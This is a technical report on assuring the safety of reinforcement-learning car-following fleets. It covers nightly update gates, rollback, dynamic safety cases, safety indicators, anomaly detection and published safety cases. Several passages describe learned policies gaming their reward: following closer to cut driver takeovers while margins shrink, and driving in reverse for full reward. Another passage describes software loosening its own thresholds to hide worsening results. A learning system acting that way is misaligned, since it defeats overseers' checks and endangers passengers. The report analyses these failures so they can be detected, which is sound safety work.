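Kendall and colleagues rewarded a car for the distance it covered without an intervention, and noticed that it might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic. That would probably be harmless, but a similar reward in the car-following fleet might not be. If the reward penalises driver takeovers, the policy could reduce them by following more closely and braking more softly, because drivers notice harsh braking at once but many tolerate a gap that is slightly too short. The reward would then rise while the safety margin shrank. The gate therefore has to measure safety with quantities that aren't part of the reward, such as the braking needed to avoid a collision.

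Safety can also get worse during training even when reward rises overall. In the simulations for *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, the agent first learned from a human and then by itself. Self-learning raised the average test return from 353 to 393 and the success rate from 83% to 91%, and the final policy crashed less often. But it also added about 140 safety violations during training, and performance fell by 20% when it began. The fall was 50% without the confidence-based choice between the human-guided and self-learned policies, and 70% without any shared control. If a product learned this way in service, customers would be in the car during that drop unless a gate blocked the weaker versions.

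A safety layer during training does not ensure that the policy improves. *Beyond Safe Execution* includes a simulated comparison with a simpler learner that followed only its own value estimates. The learner started with a policy that completed 70% of test runs safely and ended with one that completed 42% safely. The share of actions the layer had to correct rose from 3% to 37%.

### Forgetting earlier skills

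Learning something new can also make a policy worse. Neural networks store all their skills in the same parameters, so updates that improve summer driving can damage what the network learned about snow. After five months without snow, the fleet's daily data contain nothing to correct the damage.

The most thorough measurements come from Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*. They treated two learned driving planners as the deployed versions and updated each on seven groups of recorded scenarios in sequence. The updates were offline and imitated human driving, so the study shows how further training affects a driving network, but not how reinforcement learning in a car would affect it. None of the 24 series of updates, which varied in method and order, produced a final version measurably better than the deployed one in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's decisions determine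 what happens next.

For one planner, the deployed version passed 48 of 56 test scenarios. After a series of updates that trained only small added modules, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed two that it had failed before. When training also replayed up to 512 stored examples from each earlier group, it failed one of the 48 and passed two that it had failed before. Without replay, the final driving score also depended on the order of the updates. It was 0.32 in one order and 0.78 in the reverse order, compared with 0.82 for the deployed version. A fleet can't choose this order, because the seasons and traffic determine what it learns next.

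The choice of measurement can hide such losses. One planner's predicted paths ended up closer to the human recordings than the deployed version's in 6 of 12 series, yet it drove worse than the deployed version in all 12. A common measure of forgetting compares the final version with the version that had just learned each group. It showed no clear change for this planner because, on average, the earlier version already had the loss. Only the comparison with the deployed version revealed it, which supports using a fixed baseline.

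The gate also cannot rely on average scores alone, because they can hide new failures. In the series with replay, the average score rose slightly even though the planner failed a scenario it had previously passed. If that scenario were the lorry pulling out 26 metres ahead, two new successes elsewhere would not make up for the failure. The gate therefore needs *regression tests*, a fixed set of scenarios that every candidate must still pass.

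### The update gate and rollback

For the car-following fleet, a nightly gate could work like this:

1. The central server merges the day's changes into a candidate and freezes it.
2. The candidate and the baseline drive the same simulated scenarios with the same random disturbances. The gate rejects the candidate if it fails any critical scenario that the baseline passes.
3. The gate compares their rates of hard braking and short gaps on data that the learning software hasn't used, with that night's share of the error budget.
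4. If the candidate passes, the server releases it and stores the previous policy. Otherwise, the cars keep the policy they have.

Running both policies through identical scenarios makes the comparison more sensitive, because only the scenarios with different outcomes affect the result. The regression tests still cover only the scenarios someone has listed. Engineers should add a scenario after every serious incident and keep some of the listed scenarios out of the learning process, or the policy will gradually fit the tests.

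The gate also limits how the policy can learn. If the policy changed after every step, like the one in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, one car driving 1.5 hours a day at ten steps a second would produce nearly 20 million versions a year. A 5% error budget split evenly among them would allow each version an error probability of about 2.5 in a billion. The practical solution is to let the learning software change a copy of the policy while the released version drives.

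If a bad policy passes the checks, the manufacturer needs a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version. Kendall and colleagues' test car had a simple "undo" command that discarded an attempt and restored the earlier model, for example when another driver needed the road. A fleet's server needs to restore the learning software's internal state as well as the old parameters, and to remove or correct the data that led to the bad policy. Otherwise, the next night's training may produce much the same policy again.

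How far the fleet rolls back its policy also matters. If one update caused a sudden problem, returning to the previous day's policy is probably enough. If safety has declined slowly, that policy is almost as bad as the current one, and the fleet should return to the baseline. Even the baseline may no longer suit the cars if their tyres have worn or they are driving in snow for the first time, so the manufacturer should regularly retest it under current conditions.

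## Evidence gathered while the vehicle is in use

The nightly gate tests a policy on recordings and simulations made earlier, but cars and roads change afterwards. Brake pads wear, and tyres lose grip in cold weather. If the safety case assumes that a car can brake at 6 m/s², only measurements from cars in use can show that this is still true. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for continual re-evaluation of the assurance argument in operation, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

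### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a safety case that stays connected to the system in operation, so that people can act on weakening evidence before an accident. Their example comes from aviation. Engineers write the argument more formally than usual so that software can continuously compute how much confidence the current evidence justifies. The software may also help to revise the argument, though Habli's slides on the paper, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, present automated revision only as a question.

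If engineers record that the safety layer's following distance assumes braking of at least 6 m/s², and which claims depend on that distance, a program can compare measured braking with this figure and find every claim that a shortfall affects. It cannot check a statement such as "the brakes are adequate", which gives no figure to compare. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* similarly describes the aim of dynamic safety cases as re-checking design-time assumptions at run time.

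Dynamic safety cases still have few practical applications, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul et al., 2025), a paper on collaborative robots. The cycle described below for the car-following fleet is therefore hypothetical.

### One cycle in the car-following fleet

In the version of the function without an attentive driver, the safety layer enforces a gap of 39 metres at 30 m/s, which is the RSS distance for a car that can brake at 6 m/s². Claim 1.3 of the safety case is that this gap is long enough to stop in time, and it depends on the assumption that the car can brake at that rate.

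In a cold, damp week in November, the layers across the fleet request full braking 40 times. In nine of these cases the car reaches only about 5 m/s². The cars measure this with wheel-speed sensors and an accelerometer, so a dirty radar can't distort the result. At 5 m/s², the required gap is

$$15.25 + \frac{31^2}{2\cdot 5} - 56.25 \approx 55 \text{ metres},$$

so the layer has been enforcing 16 metres too little.

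*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes one way for the software to update its confidence. Counts from operation update a Bayesian prior, and the revised probabilities then pass through the rest of the safety architecture. Suppose claim 1.3 allows a braking shortfall in up to 1% of cases, and track tests gave one shortfall in 500. Adding the November data, with 9 shortfalls in 40 cases, brings the total to 10 in 540, or 1.9%, which is over the limit.

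Even that figure is too low, because the many older dry-road tests dilute a sudden change. The rate in the cold week alone was over 22%. *CUBICS* (2026) identifies this as a general gap, since run-time monitors usually report only whether the system has violated a constraint and don't account for how often each context occurs. Sorting the data by context also requires identifying the context, and a car may not be able to classify a damp road at 2 °C reliably as wet or icy.

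The subjective-logic method also tracks the amount of evidence by dividing an opinion on a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Under the usual rule, 31 successes and 9 failures give a belief of 31/42, a disbelief of 9/42 and an uncertainty of 2/42, whereas a single success gives an uncertainty of 2/3. Reporting uncertainty separately is useful because confidence calculations can mislead when there is little run-time evidence, as *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) warns.

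With claim 1.3 unsupported, claim 1 loses support too. The cars stop collecting data for learning, the server cancels the nightly merge, and each car returns to the approved policy the next time it is stationary. Changing the policy alone would not protect the passengers, because the tyres would have no more grip and the layer would still enforce 39 metres. The layer therefore switches at once to its wet-road setting, which assumes 4 m/s² and requires 79 metres, or the function becomes unavailable.

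Stopping the learning is still worthwhile because the policy may have caused the shortfall itself, by braking late and often and overheating the brakes. Engineers can test this more easily once the policy stops changing. If they find that all nine cars had summer tyres, they could lower the braking performance assumed below a certain temperature, or exclude these conditions from the operational design domain. Learning can resume from the approved policy after new track tests and an assessor's review of the changed argument.

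### Safety performance indicators

The comparison of measured with assumed braking is an example of a *safety performance indicator*, or SPI. UL 4600 requires SPIs and defines them as metrics with thresholds on which claims in the safety case depend. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim is false if its indicator crosses the threshold, but can also be false when the indicator has not crossed it.

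*Lagging* indicators count harm or near misses that have already happened. *Leading* indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, are meant to give warning before a serious loss. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, crashes are in any case too rare to give a quick alarm. Three indicators for the example are:

| Indicator | Claim it tests | Kind |
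|---|---|---|
| Safety-layer interventions per hour | The policy needs the layer at most once in ten hours | Leading |
| Gap violations | The layer keeps the required gap unless another driver has just cut in | Lagging |
| Distance of the policy from its approved version | Evidence gathered with the approved policy still applies | Leading |

If a layer fails on one demand in a million, limiting interventions to one in ten hours limits its failures to one in 10 million hours. Across the fleet, this limit allows 150 interventions a day. Daily counts vary by chance, so the team might set the alarm threshold at 190, which a fleet exactly at the limit would reach on about one day in a thousand. If the true rate rose to twice the limit, the fleet would record about 300 interventions on the first day, and the alarm would be practically certain. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*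 (Denney and Pai, 2024) makes a similar connection more generally, using the risk model behind a system's safety architecture to interpret its safety measurements.

A gap violation directly contradicts the safety case's claim about following distance, so even one calls for an investigation. The team has to decide how long the car may remain too close after another vehicle cuts in, or ordinary traffic will produce frequent violations.

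For the policy's distance from the approved version, the server can run both policies on the same $N$ stored driving states and average the difference between their requested accelerations:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|a_{\text{new}}(s_i) - a_{\text{approved}}(s_i)\big| .$$

Computing $D$ requires no new driving, and the server can do it before releasing a policy. A large $D$ means that the exposure ratings, sensor error bounds and simulator checks based on the approved policy may no longer apply. The new policy isn't necessarily dangerous, since leaving other vehicles more room also increases $D$. A small $D$ can hide large differences in a few states. If the policies agree on 95% of the states and differ by 2 m/s² on the rest, the average difference is only 0.1 m/s². Cut-ins therefore need a separate limit, because they may make up only a small share of the states.

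UL 4600 also requires the team to store each measurement with the configuration it belongs to, which in this fleet means the policy version. At each software update, the team must check whether the indicators need changing. That is reasonable for four releases a year, but with nightly policy updates the team would have to choose indicators that stay meaningful whatever the fleet learns.

Crossing a threshold must trigger a response. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lower speeds and a smaller operating area to grounding the fleet. The time available to respond depends on the increase in risk and the number of vehicles. A one-day delay adds 1,500 hours of exposure in the example fleet, but 1.5 million hours in a fleet of a million cars.

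### Recognising unfamiliar situations

These indicators require hours or days of driving, but a car that meets its first snowstorm must detect the unfamiliar conditions within seconds. Researchers call such conditions *out of distribution*, meaning that they differ from the data the policy learned from. A policy outputs an acceleration for any input, so its output alone does not show that the conditions are unfamiliar.

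*Ensemble disagreement* is a common way to detect the difference. Developers train several networks, each on a different random sample of the same recordings, to predict the next state from the current state and action. Where there were plenty of recordings, the networks have learned much the same thing. Elsewhere nothing has made them agree. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write the score for $M$ networks as

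$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1}\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ is the prediction of network $m$ and $\bar s_{t+1}$ the average prediction. Suppose five networks predict how hard the car will slow down when the policy requests 2 m/s². On a familiar road they predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and the score is 0.004. With wheel-slip readings that none of them has seen before, they predict 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0, and the score is 0.16, forty times higher. A threshold between the two would hand control to a conventional cruise control. The score is not a probability, though. Mittag and colleagues stress that disagreement is only a proxy for what the networks don't know.

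Disagreement among the networks can miss a change that doesn't show in the inputs. When the brakes are worn, for example, the speed, gap and closing speed all look ordinary, and all five networks confidently predict 2.0. Only comparing the prediction with what the car then did reveals the error. A *dynamics detector* makes this comparison at every step.

If the ensemble trains online on the same daily data as the policy, a week of snow makes snow familiar to it, and its alarms stop even if the policy still drives badly in snow. The ensemble therefore has to stay frozen, along with the evidence it protects. A frozen ensemble will also raise alarms when the policy has changed, because, as Mittag and colleagues note, an agent's actions help determine which situations it meets next.

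### Effects on safety in experiments

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested what detection contributes to safety. They used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. They froze the policy after training, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. They then changed the task in five ways, ran each version 100 times, and counted the runs in which the box fell to the floor or more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

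The team compared three detectors. One measures how far a single state lies from the training data, one predicts several steps ahead, and one is a dynamics detector from the team's earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023). None of them scores ensemble disagreement itself. They did well by the usual measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a step from a changed task scores higher than a normal one. The average AUROC was about 0.9 for all three.

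That measure ignores whether the alarm comes early enough. Haider and colleagues therefore replayed each run that had ended in a dangerous fall and froze the arm at earlier and earlier moments, until they found the last one at which doing nothing would have prevented the fall. An alarm counted only if it came before that moment. These are the results for the dynamics detector:

| Change to the task | Runs with a dangerous fall | Preventable by stopping | Falls flagged in time | False-positive rate |
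|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

Averaged over the five changes, the detectors flagged 52%, 55% and 65% of the falls in time, with false-positive rates between 81% and 85%. These percentages match whole numbers of falls only if they include the falls that stopping could not prevent. If so, the dynamics detector caught about 122 of the 198 falls, or roughly four fifths of the 151 preventable ones. The results for the moving box were so poor largely because a motionless arm was a poor fallback.

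The detector never actually stopped the arm, so its effect on safety is inferred from replays. They suggest that detection with a crude fallback could have prevented about three in five falls, but would have interrupted most of the runs in which nothing was wrong. That is acceptable for a robot arm, but a car at 30 m/s can't simply do nothing. If a cruise control took over at every harmless anomaly instead, the learned policy would rarely control the car.

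The heavy box is the closest match to a loaded car, because its weight can't be observed until the gripper lifts it, just as a car's load can't be observed until the car accelerates or brakes. The two other detectors flagged only 10% and 13% of those falls in time.

Haider and colleagues conclude that, for an assurance argument, a team must justify its confidence that it understands which kinds of unfamiliar situation can arise, that the detector finds those kinds, and that the detector, threshold and fallback together reduce the failure rate. Schmoeller da Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues (2023) also discuss what such an argument needs. In their simulations, uncertainty estimates helped to identify scenarios in which agents can cause accidents with obstacles unlike those in training, which supports a more hopeful view of these estimates.

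Later work has mostly made the measurements stricter. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues found that state-of-the-art detectors could not identify the new kinds of anomaly they tested, whereas their own detector, which looks for patterns over time, did so reliably. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a common test is flawed because prediction errors tend to rise towards the end of a run even in undisturbed runs, so an apparent detection may only reflect this trend. Comparing each score with the score at the same point in an undisturbed run removes the effect.

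Mittag and colleagues make that comparison in a benchmark that tests eight detectors against nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated spacecraft landing. Several detectors found corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime with high accuracy, but delayed observations and changes in how the craft responds to actions were difficult to detect. Delay matters less in the car because the safety layer already rejects old gap readings. A change in how the car responds to braking is a harder problem and, for this fleet, a more likely one.

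None of these results comes from road traffic. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, by Gardille and Ahmad, addresses driving, but it is a short student abstract.

### Silent failures, shared sensors and thresholds

A detector that misses a situation produces the same output as one that has nothing to report, so a month without alarms is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Engineers can replay recordings of known anomalies through the detector while the car is parked and check that it responds, but this tests only the kinds of anomaly somebody has thought of. Ratiu and colleagues propose *meta-SPIs*, which monitor the other indicators. One of them reports when a high-level claim fails although no lower-level indicator gave warning, for instance when a gap violation occurs without any earlier rise in interventions. It reveals a blind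 spot only after the lower-level indicators have missed a problem, but discovering this through a gap violation is much less harmful than discovering it through a crash. The safety case should not depend on detection for its main claim. The layer has to keep the car safe in unfamiliar traffic even without an alarm, and alarms should prompt additional caution.

Shared sensors are a worse problem, because one fault can make every indicator look better. Suppose slush on the radar makes each gap appear 10 metres longer. The policy follows more closely, the layer doesn't intervene, and the cars record no gap violations. The policy's distance from its approved version, which the server computes from stored states, doesn't change. The number of interventions may fall. A lower limit on interventions would help, since a drop from 150 a day to 60 with no new policy is as suspicious as a rise. A stronger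 remedy is information that doesn't come from the radar, such as a camera's estimate of the gap, interventions by an attentive driver, workshop inspections, or accident reports from insurers and the police.

Thresholds are easy to set by habit. Haider and colleagues used a common rule that accepts 99% of the readings from familiar conditions. In a car that takes ten readings a second, the remaining 1% would mean 360 alarms in every hour of perfectly normal driving. One way to avoid this is to add up small deviations over time, as the *cumulative sum* detector in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark does. Let $e_t$ be the braking shortfall in the $t$-th firm braking, and

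$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - 0.1),$$

with an alarm when $g_t$ reaches 2. One odd result of 1 m/s² isn't enough, but a steady shortfall of 0.3 m/s² triggers the alarm after ten brakings. The team can then relate the threshold to the claim. A car that brakes at 5.7 instead of 6 m/s² needs a gap of about 43 metres, so accepting this threshold means accepting ten firm brakings with a gap up to 4 metres too short. An assessor can agree or disagree with that. There is nothing comparable to discuss in a bare percentile.

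### Who may change the argument

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes traditional practice as establishing enough confidence to approve a system for service and expecting few changes to the argument afterwards. On this view, if operation forces an update, the argument was invalid to begin with. This is too strict for a car, since an assumption about grip that holds in July can be false in November. But it protects independent assessment, because an assessor approves a particular argument, and if software rewrites that argument overnight, nobody independent has approved the new one.

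A self-revising case could also change its assumptions and thresholds to fit worsening results, which would turn the display green again without making any car safer. When measured braking falls to 5 m/s², the quickest way to restore support for the braking assumption is to lower it from 6 to 5 m/s² and leave the gap at 39 metres. When interventions reach 300 a day, software that fits thresholds to recent data will raise the threshold.

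*ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering systems around their assurance cases, answers part of this objection by separating evaluation from control. The run-time evaluation reports whether the case is still valid. It must not take control of the system, but the system may use the report to return to a safe state.

ENTRUST, which Calinescu and colleagues published in 2017 for software that reconfigures itself, gives automation a larger role. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes it as combining verification at design time and at run time, with an assurance case that evolves with the system. For the car-following fleet, engineers could write the argument in advance and leave a placeholder that an automatic check would fill every night with evidence about the current policy. The assessor would approve the argument's structure and the check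 beforehand. In practice, the evidence would be the update gate's test results, with all their limits, rather than a proof.

People revise an *agile safety case* in small steps. *Agile safety case for vehicle trial operations* (Myklebust, Stålhane and Wu, 2022) applies the approach to trials of slow self-driving buses and draws on more than a hundred earlier safety-case projects, mainly on railways. The developers add information to the case as it becomes available and get the assessor's reaction early. For a security patch, they first analyse its impact and update the safety case only if the patch affects safety. *An Agile Approach to Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Kaiser, Soden and colleagues, 2025) proposes joining design, safety analysis and simulation in one digital workflow to speed up this work. Even so, a development cycle often takes two to four weeks, and the fleet goes through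 14 to 28 policies in that time. The approach therefore suits a new braking assumption or a revised threshold much better than it suits nightly learning.

It would be sensible to let the fleet's software make the cars more cautious without human approval. It could lower the confidence in a claim, stop the learning, restore the approved policy or lengthen the following gap. Changing a claim, an assumption or a threshold, or restarting the learning, would need an engineer's approval and an independent review. False alarms would then reduce availability and cost money, giving the manufacturer a reason to improve the detectors but also a temptation to loosen the thresholds.

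Human approval also works only if people rarely have to give it. An engineer who must approve a changed safety argument every morning will soon approve it without reading it. This is another reason to prefer an argument that doesn't depend on the current policy.

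## Published safety cases for reinforcement learning and what they show

An engineer writing a safety case that covers policies not yet learned has few published examples to follow. Sivakumar analysed 224 studies on safety cases from 2012 to 2022 and found very few complete safety cases that researchers can read. Publishing a safety case can expose a sensitive design to competitors or attackers, and writing one by hand takes a large team a long time. Manufacturers may well have better arguments than the published ones, which come mostly from universities. The published work on reinforcement learning includes a general argument from 2018, a safety case for a model car, and an assurance method that uses a simulated delivery vehicle as its example.

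### An argument about changing configurations

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) start from the problem that a system's decisions may change as it learns. In traditional safety work, or "Safety-I", engineers predict how a system can fail and constrain it accordingly, so the safety case is valid only while those predictions hold. In "Safety-II", they judge a system by how well it copes with conditions that nobody predicted. Bragg and Habli consider Safety-II a better match for software that learns.

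Their top claim is that the reinforcement learning system is acceptably safe, given definitions of "acceptably safe", of the system and of its environment. They support it by arguing over the configurations the system can be in, with four sub-claims:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- It can reconfigure safely, meaning that its response to a reward or penalty introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
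- If it can't reconfigure safely, it can make a safe transition to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state provides at least minimum safety, perhaps with reduced functions.

In the car-following fleet, the safe-configuration claim would cover today's policy, and the reconfiguration claim would cover the overnight change to tomorrow's. The transition would be a handover to a conventional cruise control at 30 m/s, and the fail-safe state would be driving under that cruise control.

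Bragg and Habli describe only the claim about a safe configuration as undeveloped, which in GSN means that it still needs support. They expect verification and validation, some of it at run time, to provide that support. The other three claims also lack evidence, which Bragg and Habli acknowledge each will need but leave outside the scope of their paper. The argument is therefore a list of what a manufacturer would have to show, and it is useful because it gives the act of changing its own claim.

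A safety case can argue separately that each configuration is safe and that each update introduces no new hazardous behaviour, but how useful this is depends on how often the policy changes. If it changes after every action, the system is always reconfiguring, and there is no time to gather evidence that a particular configuration is safe. If it changes nightly, the policy is fixed between updates, so the two claims can be assessed separately. Even then, the statistical comparison used to approve each update cannot establish that the update introduces no new hazardous behaviour.

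The four claims also seem not to cover the case where the system has learned something dangerous and no monitor has detected it. The system is then in an unsafe configuration, and nothing triggers a move to a safe one. Bragg and Habli discuss this as an open challenge. They want leading indicators to reveal the drift towards danger before an accident, but add that choosing them requires understanding what the system has learned. An assessor would probably ask for a fifth claim, that the system recognises an unsafe configuration in time. The robot-arm detectors that Haider and colleagues tested would support this claim only weakly, because they missed many dangerous falls.

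Bragg and Habli argue that a system may need to make mistakes to learn what is safest, as a child learns about hot surfaces by touching one, and that excessive constraints could make the system less safe overall. But they also accept that nobody will deploy such systems unless the systems comply with strict safety constraints. They suggest letting the system make its mistakes in a simulator, though the simulator will differ from the real environment. Phan and colleagues' simulated rover learned similarly, from unsafe proposals that it never carried out.

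### AMLAS, the method behind both worked examples

The safety cases for the model car and the delivery vehicle both rely on AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, a reusable GSN template, with its own evidence. Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL.

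| Stage | What the team does in AMLAS | What is different in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Allocates some of the system's safety requirements to the learned component | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements on the model | Requirements concern sequences of actions and overlap with those on the whole system |
| 3. Data management | Collects separate data for training, internal tests and verification | Three plans replace the three datasets |
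| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models, picks one and records the reasons | The record includes the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Has people independent of the developers test the model or prove properties of it | The tests look for situations in which the policy fails, including ones where it exploits its reward |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model, tests the system and prepares for wrong outputs | The log of wrong behaviour covers sequences of states |

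Hawkins and colleagues give an example of stage 2. The system-level requirement is that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. For a neural network that draws boxes around people, the requirement must be more specific, such as that no box may be over 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

AMLAS focuses mainly on offline supervised learning. Hawkins and colleagues thought its guidance might also benefit reinforcement learning, particularly the parts on safety requirements and data management. However, Imrie and colleagues had to change the data management guidance the most, because a reinforcement learner produces its data by acting.

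The team must repeat stage 6 whenever it updates the learning component, which means 365 rounds of integration testing a year for the car-following fleet. Wherever possible, these tests must use the real vehicle or its real hardware connected to a simulator. One permitted method is *shadow deployment*, in which the new system runs in real traffic while a proven one stays in control. A candidate policy could spend a day computing accelerations that no car executes. This would show whether the policy requests too little braking behind a lorry, but not how traffic would have responded to its driving.

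The deployment argument also includes a claim that the component continues to meet its requirements throughout operation. This claim has two parts. The design must detect predictable errors and respond to them acceptably, and the observed behaviour must remain safe. Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to separate guidance for the second part, which is the one a learning fleet needs most.

The first complete example is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), which applies all six AMLAS stages to the pedestrian-recognition network in an emergency-braking system called SMIRK. Borg and colleagues believe that nobody outside the AMLAS team had used the method so fully before. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and in a deliberately tiny operational design domain, yet its safety case has 34 artefacts (the documented requirements, datasets, logs and results). Sivakumar says the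 project took about two years. Borg and colleagues also found that the formula for choosing among trained models contains essential trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. They exclude reinforcement learning from their discussion because SMIRK doesn't use it.

### A model car at a four-way junction

Sivakumar set out to do for reinforcement learning roughly what Borg and colleagues had done for supervised learning, using an existing system. Yuan and colleagues had taught a QCar to cross an indoor junction without traffic lights, where up to four cars meet. The QCar is a scale-model car made by Quanser for teaching and research, with lidar, cameras and an onboard computer. The learning car can turn left, turn right or go straight. The others go straight at one of five speeds between 0.3 and 1.5 m/s, each in a conservative or aggressive style that is unknown to the learning car.

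Yuan and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator using *level-k reasoning*, an idea from game theory. A level-0 driver follows fixed moves, a level-1 driver assumes everyone else is at level 0, and a level-2 driver assumes everyone else is at level 1. The final "adaptive policy" combines the strengths of levels 1 and 2. A conventional controller steers the vehicle.

The hazard analysis produced two safety goals, to prevent collisions with other vehicles and to prevent unintended acceleration. Both merely negate a hazard, which Birch and colleagues warn against. Neither specifies an amount or duration, so a tester can't determine how much unintended acceleration would violate the second goal. Sivakumar treats both goals as ways of avoiding collisions, and the requirements that follow cover slowing down and giving way but don't limit acceleration.

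Sivakumar used only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS, and produced ten artefacts and three arguments. The scoping argument is that the policy meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. The requirements argument is that the developed model satisfies the detailed requirements and that these are valid, and the deployment argument is that the car still satisfies them after integration.

Sivakumar leaves out stages 3, 4 and 5 on the grounds that Yuan and colleagues had already finished that work. This is reasonable for the data and the training, but stage 5 is verification, which AMLAS requires to be independent of the developers. A finished system needs independent verification as much as an unfinished one, but Sivakumar relies on results that the developers published themselves.

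One requirement is that the car avoid collisions in at least 96% of crossings. This allows up to one collision in every 25 crossings, which is tolerable for model cars at walking pace. A commuter who crossed ten such junctions a day in a car that only just met this requirement would crash about once every two or three days.

The thesis gives no measured success rate for this requirement and no number of trials. Its evidence is four scenarios with different mixtures of conservative and aggressive drivers, and the cars crossed safely in all of them. If each scenario ran once, four successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a 96% success rate at the same confidence would take at least 74 crossings without a collision, in situations representative of those the car can meet. Even with fixed arrival times, three other cars with two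 driving styles and five speeds each allow 1,000 combinations, or 3,000 with the learning car's three directions.

The argument also uses the same four scenarios twice, as evidence that the requirements are valid and as evidence that the integrated car meets them. Successful crossings may support the second claim, but they can't show that the requirements are valid, because a car can cross safely four times even if the team has forgotten a requirement. The thesis describes these results as simulation results in some passages and hardware results in others, so it isn't clear how much of the evidence comes from physical cars.

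Sivakumar's plan had a third phase, *change impact analysis*. If the algorithm or the car changed, the team would work out which parts of the safety case the change affected, repeat the relevant stages and update the argument. This phase would be a step towards a dynamic safety case, and it would be the main activity for a fleet that learns. Sivakumar carried out only the first two phases because nothing in the system had changed.

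### The delivery vehicle in AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues object that the QCar case applies AMLAS after the fact and only in part. Their own example, the simulated delivery vehicle, starts with the requirements. The vehicle has 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. It must reach its destination before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones, and hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

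The policy controls the whole vehicle, so in stage 2 these requirements pass to the developers almost unchanged. They would need more translation for a policy that controls only part of a vehicle. Whether braking at 0.5 m/s² is safe depends on what happens in the seconds before and after it, so Imrie and colleagues recommend judging a sequence of steps instead of comparing single actions with a correct answer.

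In stage 3, the team must give the learner the right experience. AMLAS assesses data for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same properties to a simulator. Its dynamics must match reality (accuracy), its situations must cover the operating environment (completeness), and its sensor readings must resemble those of the deployed vehicle (relevance). For balance, the training plan must make the learner explore and return to situations where necessary. In the example, every episode places the vehicle, destination, obstacle and hazardous zones at random. Episodes can last 500 time steps, twice what the energy supply allows, so that the learner can explore more.

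The verification team writes its plan separately, and the developers can't see it. Besides the random trials and those that start near the obstacle (0.2 to 0.3 metres away), it includes 5,000 runs from which the team builds a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability of each outcome in that model. The results were:

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test (1,000 trials) | Random verification (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
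|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in hazardous zones | At most 20 on a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The developers would have passed this policy, but it failed verification because runs that started near the obstacle did not meet the requirements on reaching the destination and on hazardous zones. This supports the method, since a second team with its own plan found a weakness that had been hidden in the average of 1,000 random trials.

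Imrie and colleagues therefore describe Stage 6 without carrying it out. They suggest that the team would log the sequence of states before each crash and might add a safety layer that overrides the policy. The team would also look for odd learned behaviour, such as always driving in reverse, which may earn full reward but make the goods fall off the back of the vehicle.

### How far the numbers support the requirements

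A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 57 to 63%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. A policy that succeeds on 58% of missions would score 60% or more in about one such test in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60%, the developers would have needed about 625 successes. With an observed rate as close to the limit as 60.2%, they would have needed roughly 160,000 trials.

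The same caution applies to the failure. For the 250 starts near the obstacle, the interval around 57.6% runs from about 51 to 64%, so chance alone could explain the shortfall. The requirement also may not apply to those starts separately, since it doesn't specify a distribution of starting positions, and a vehicle can reach its destination on 60% of all missions while doing worse on the difficult ones.

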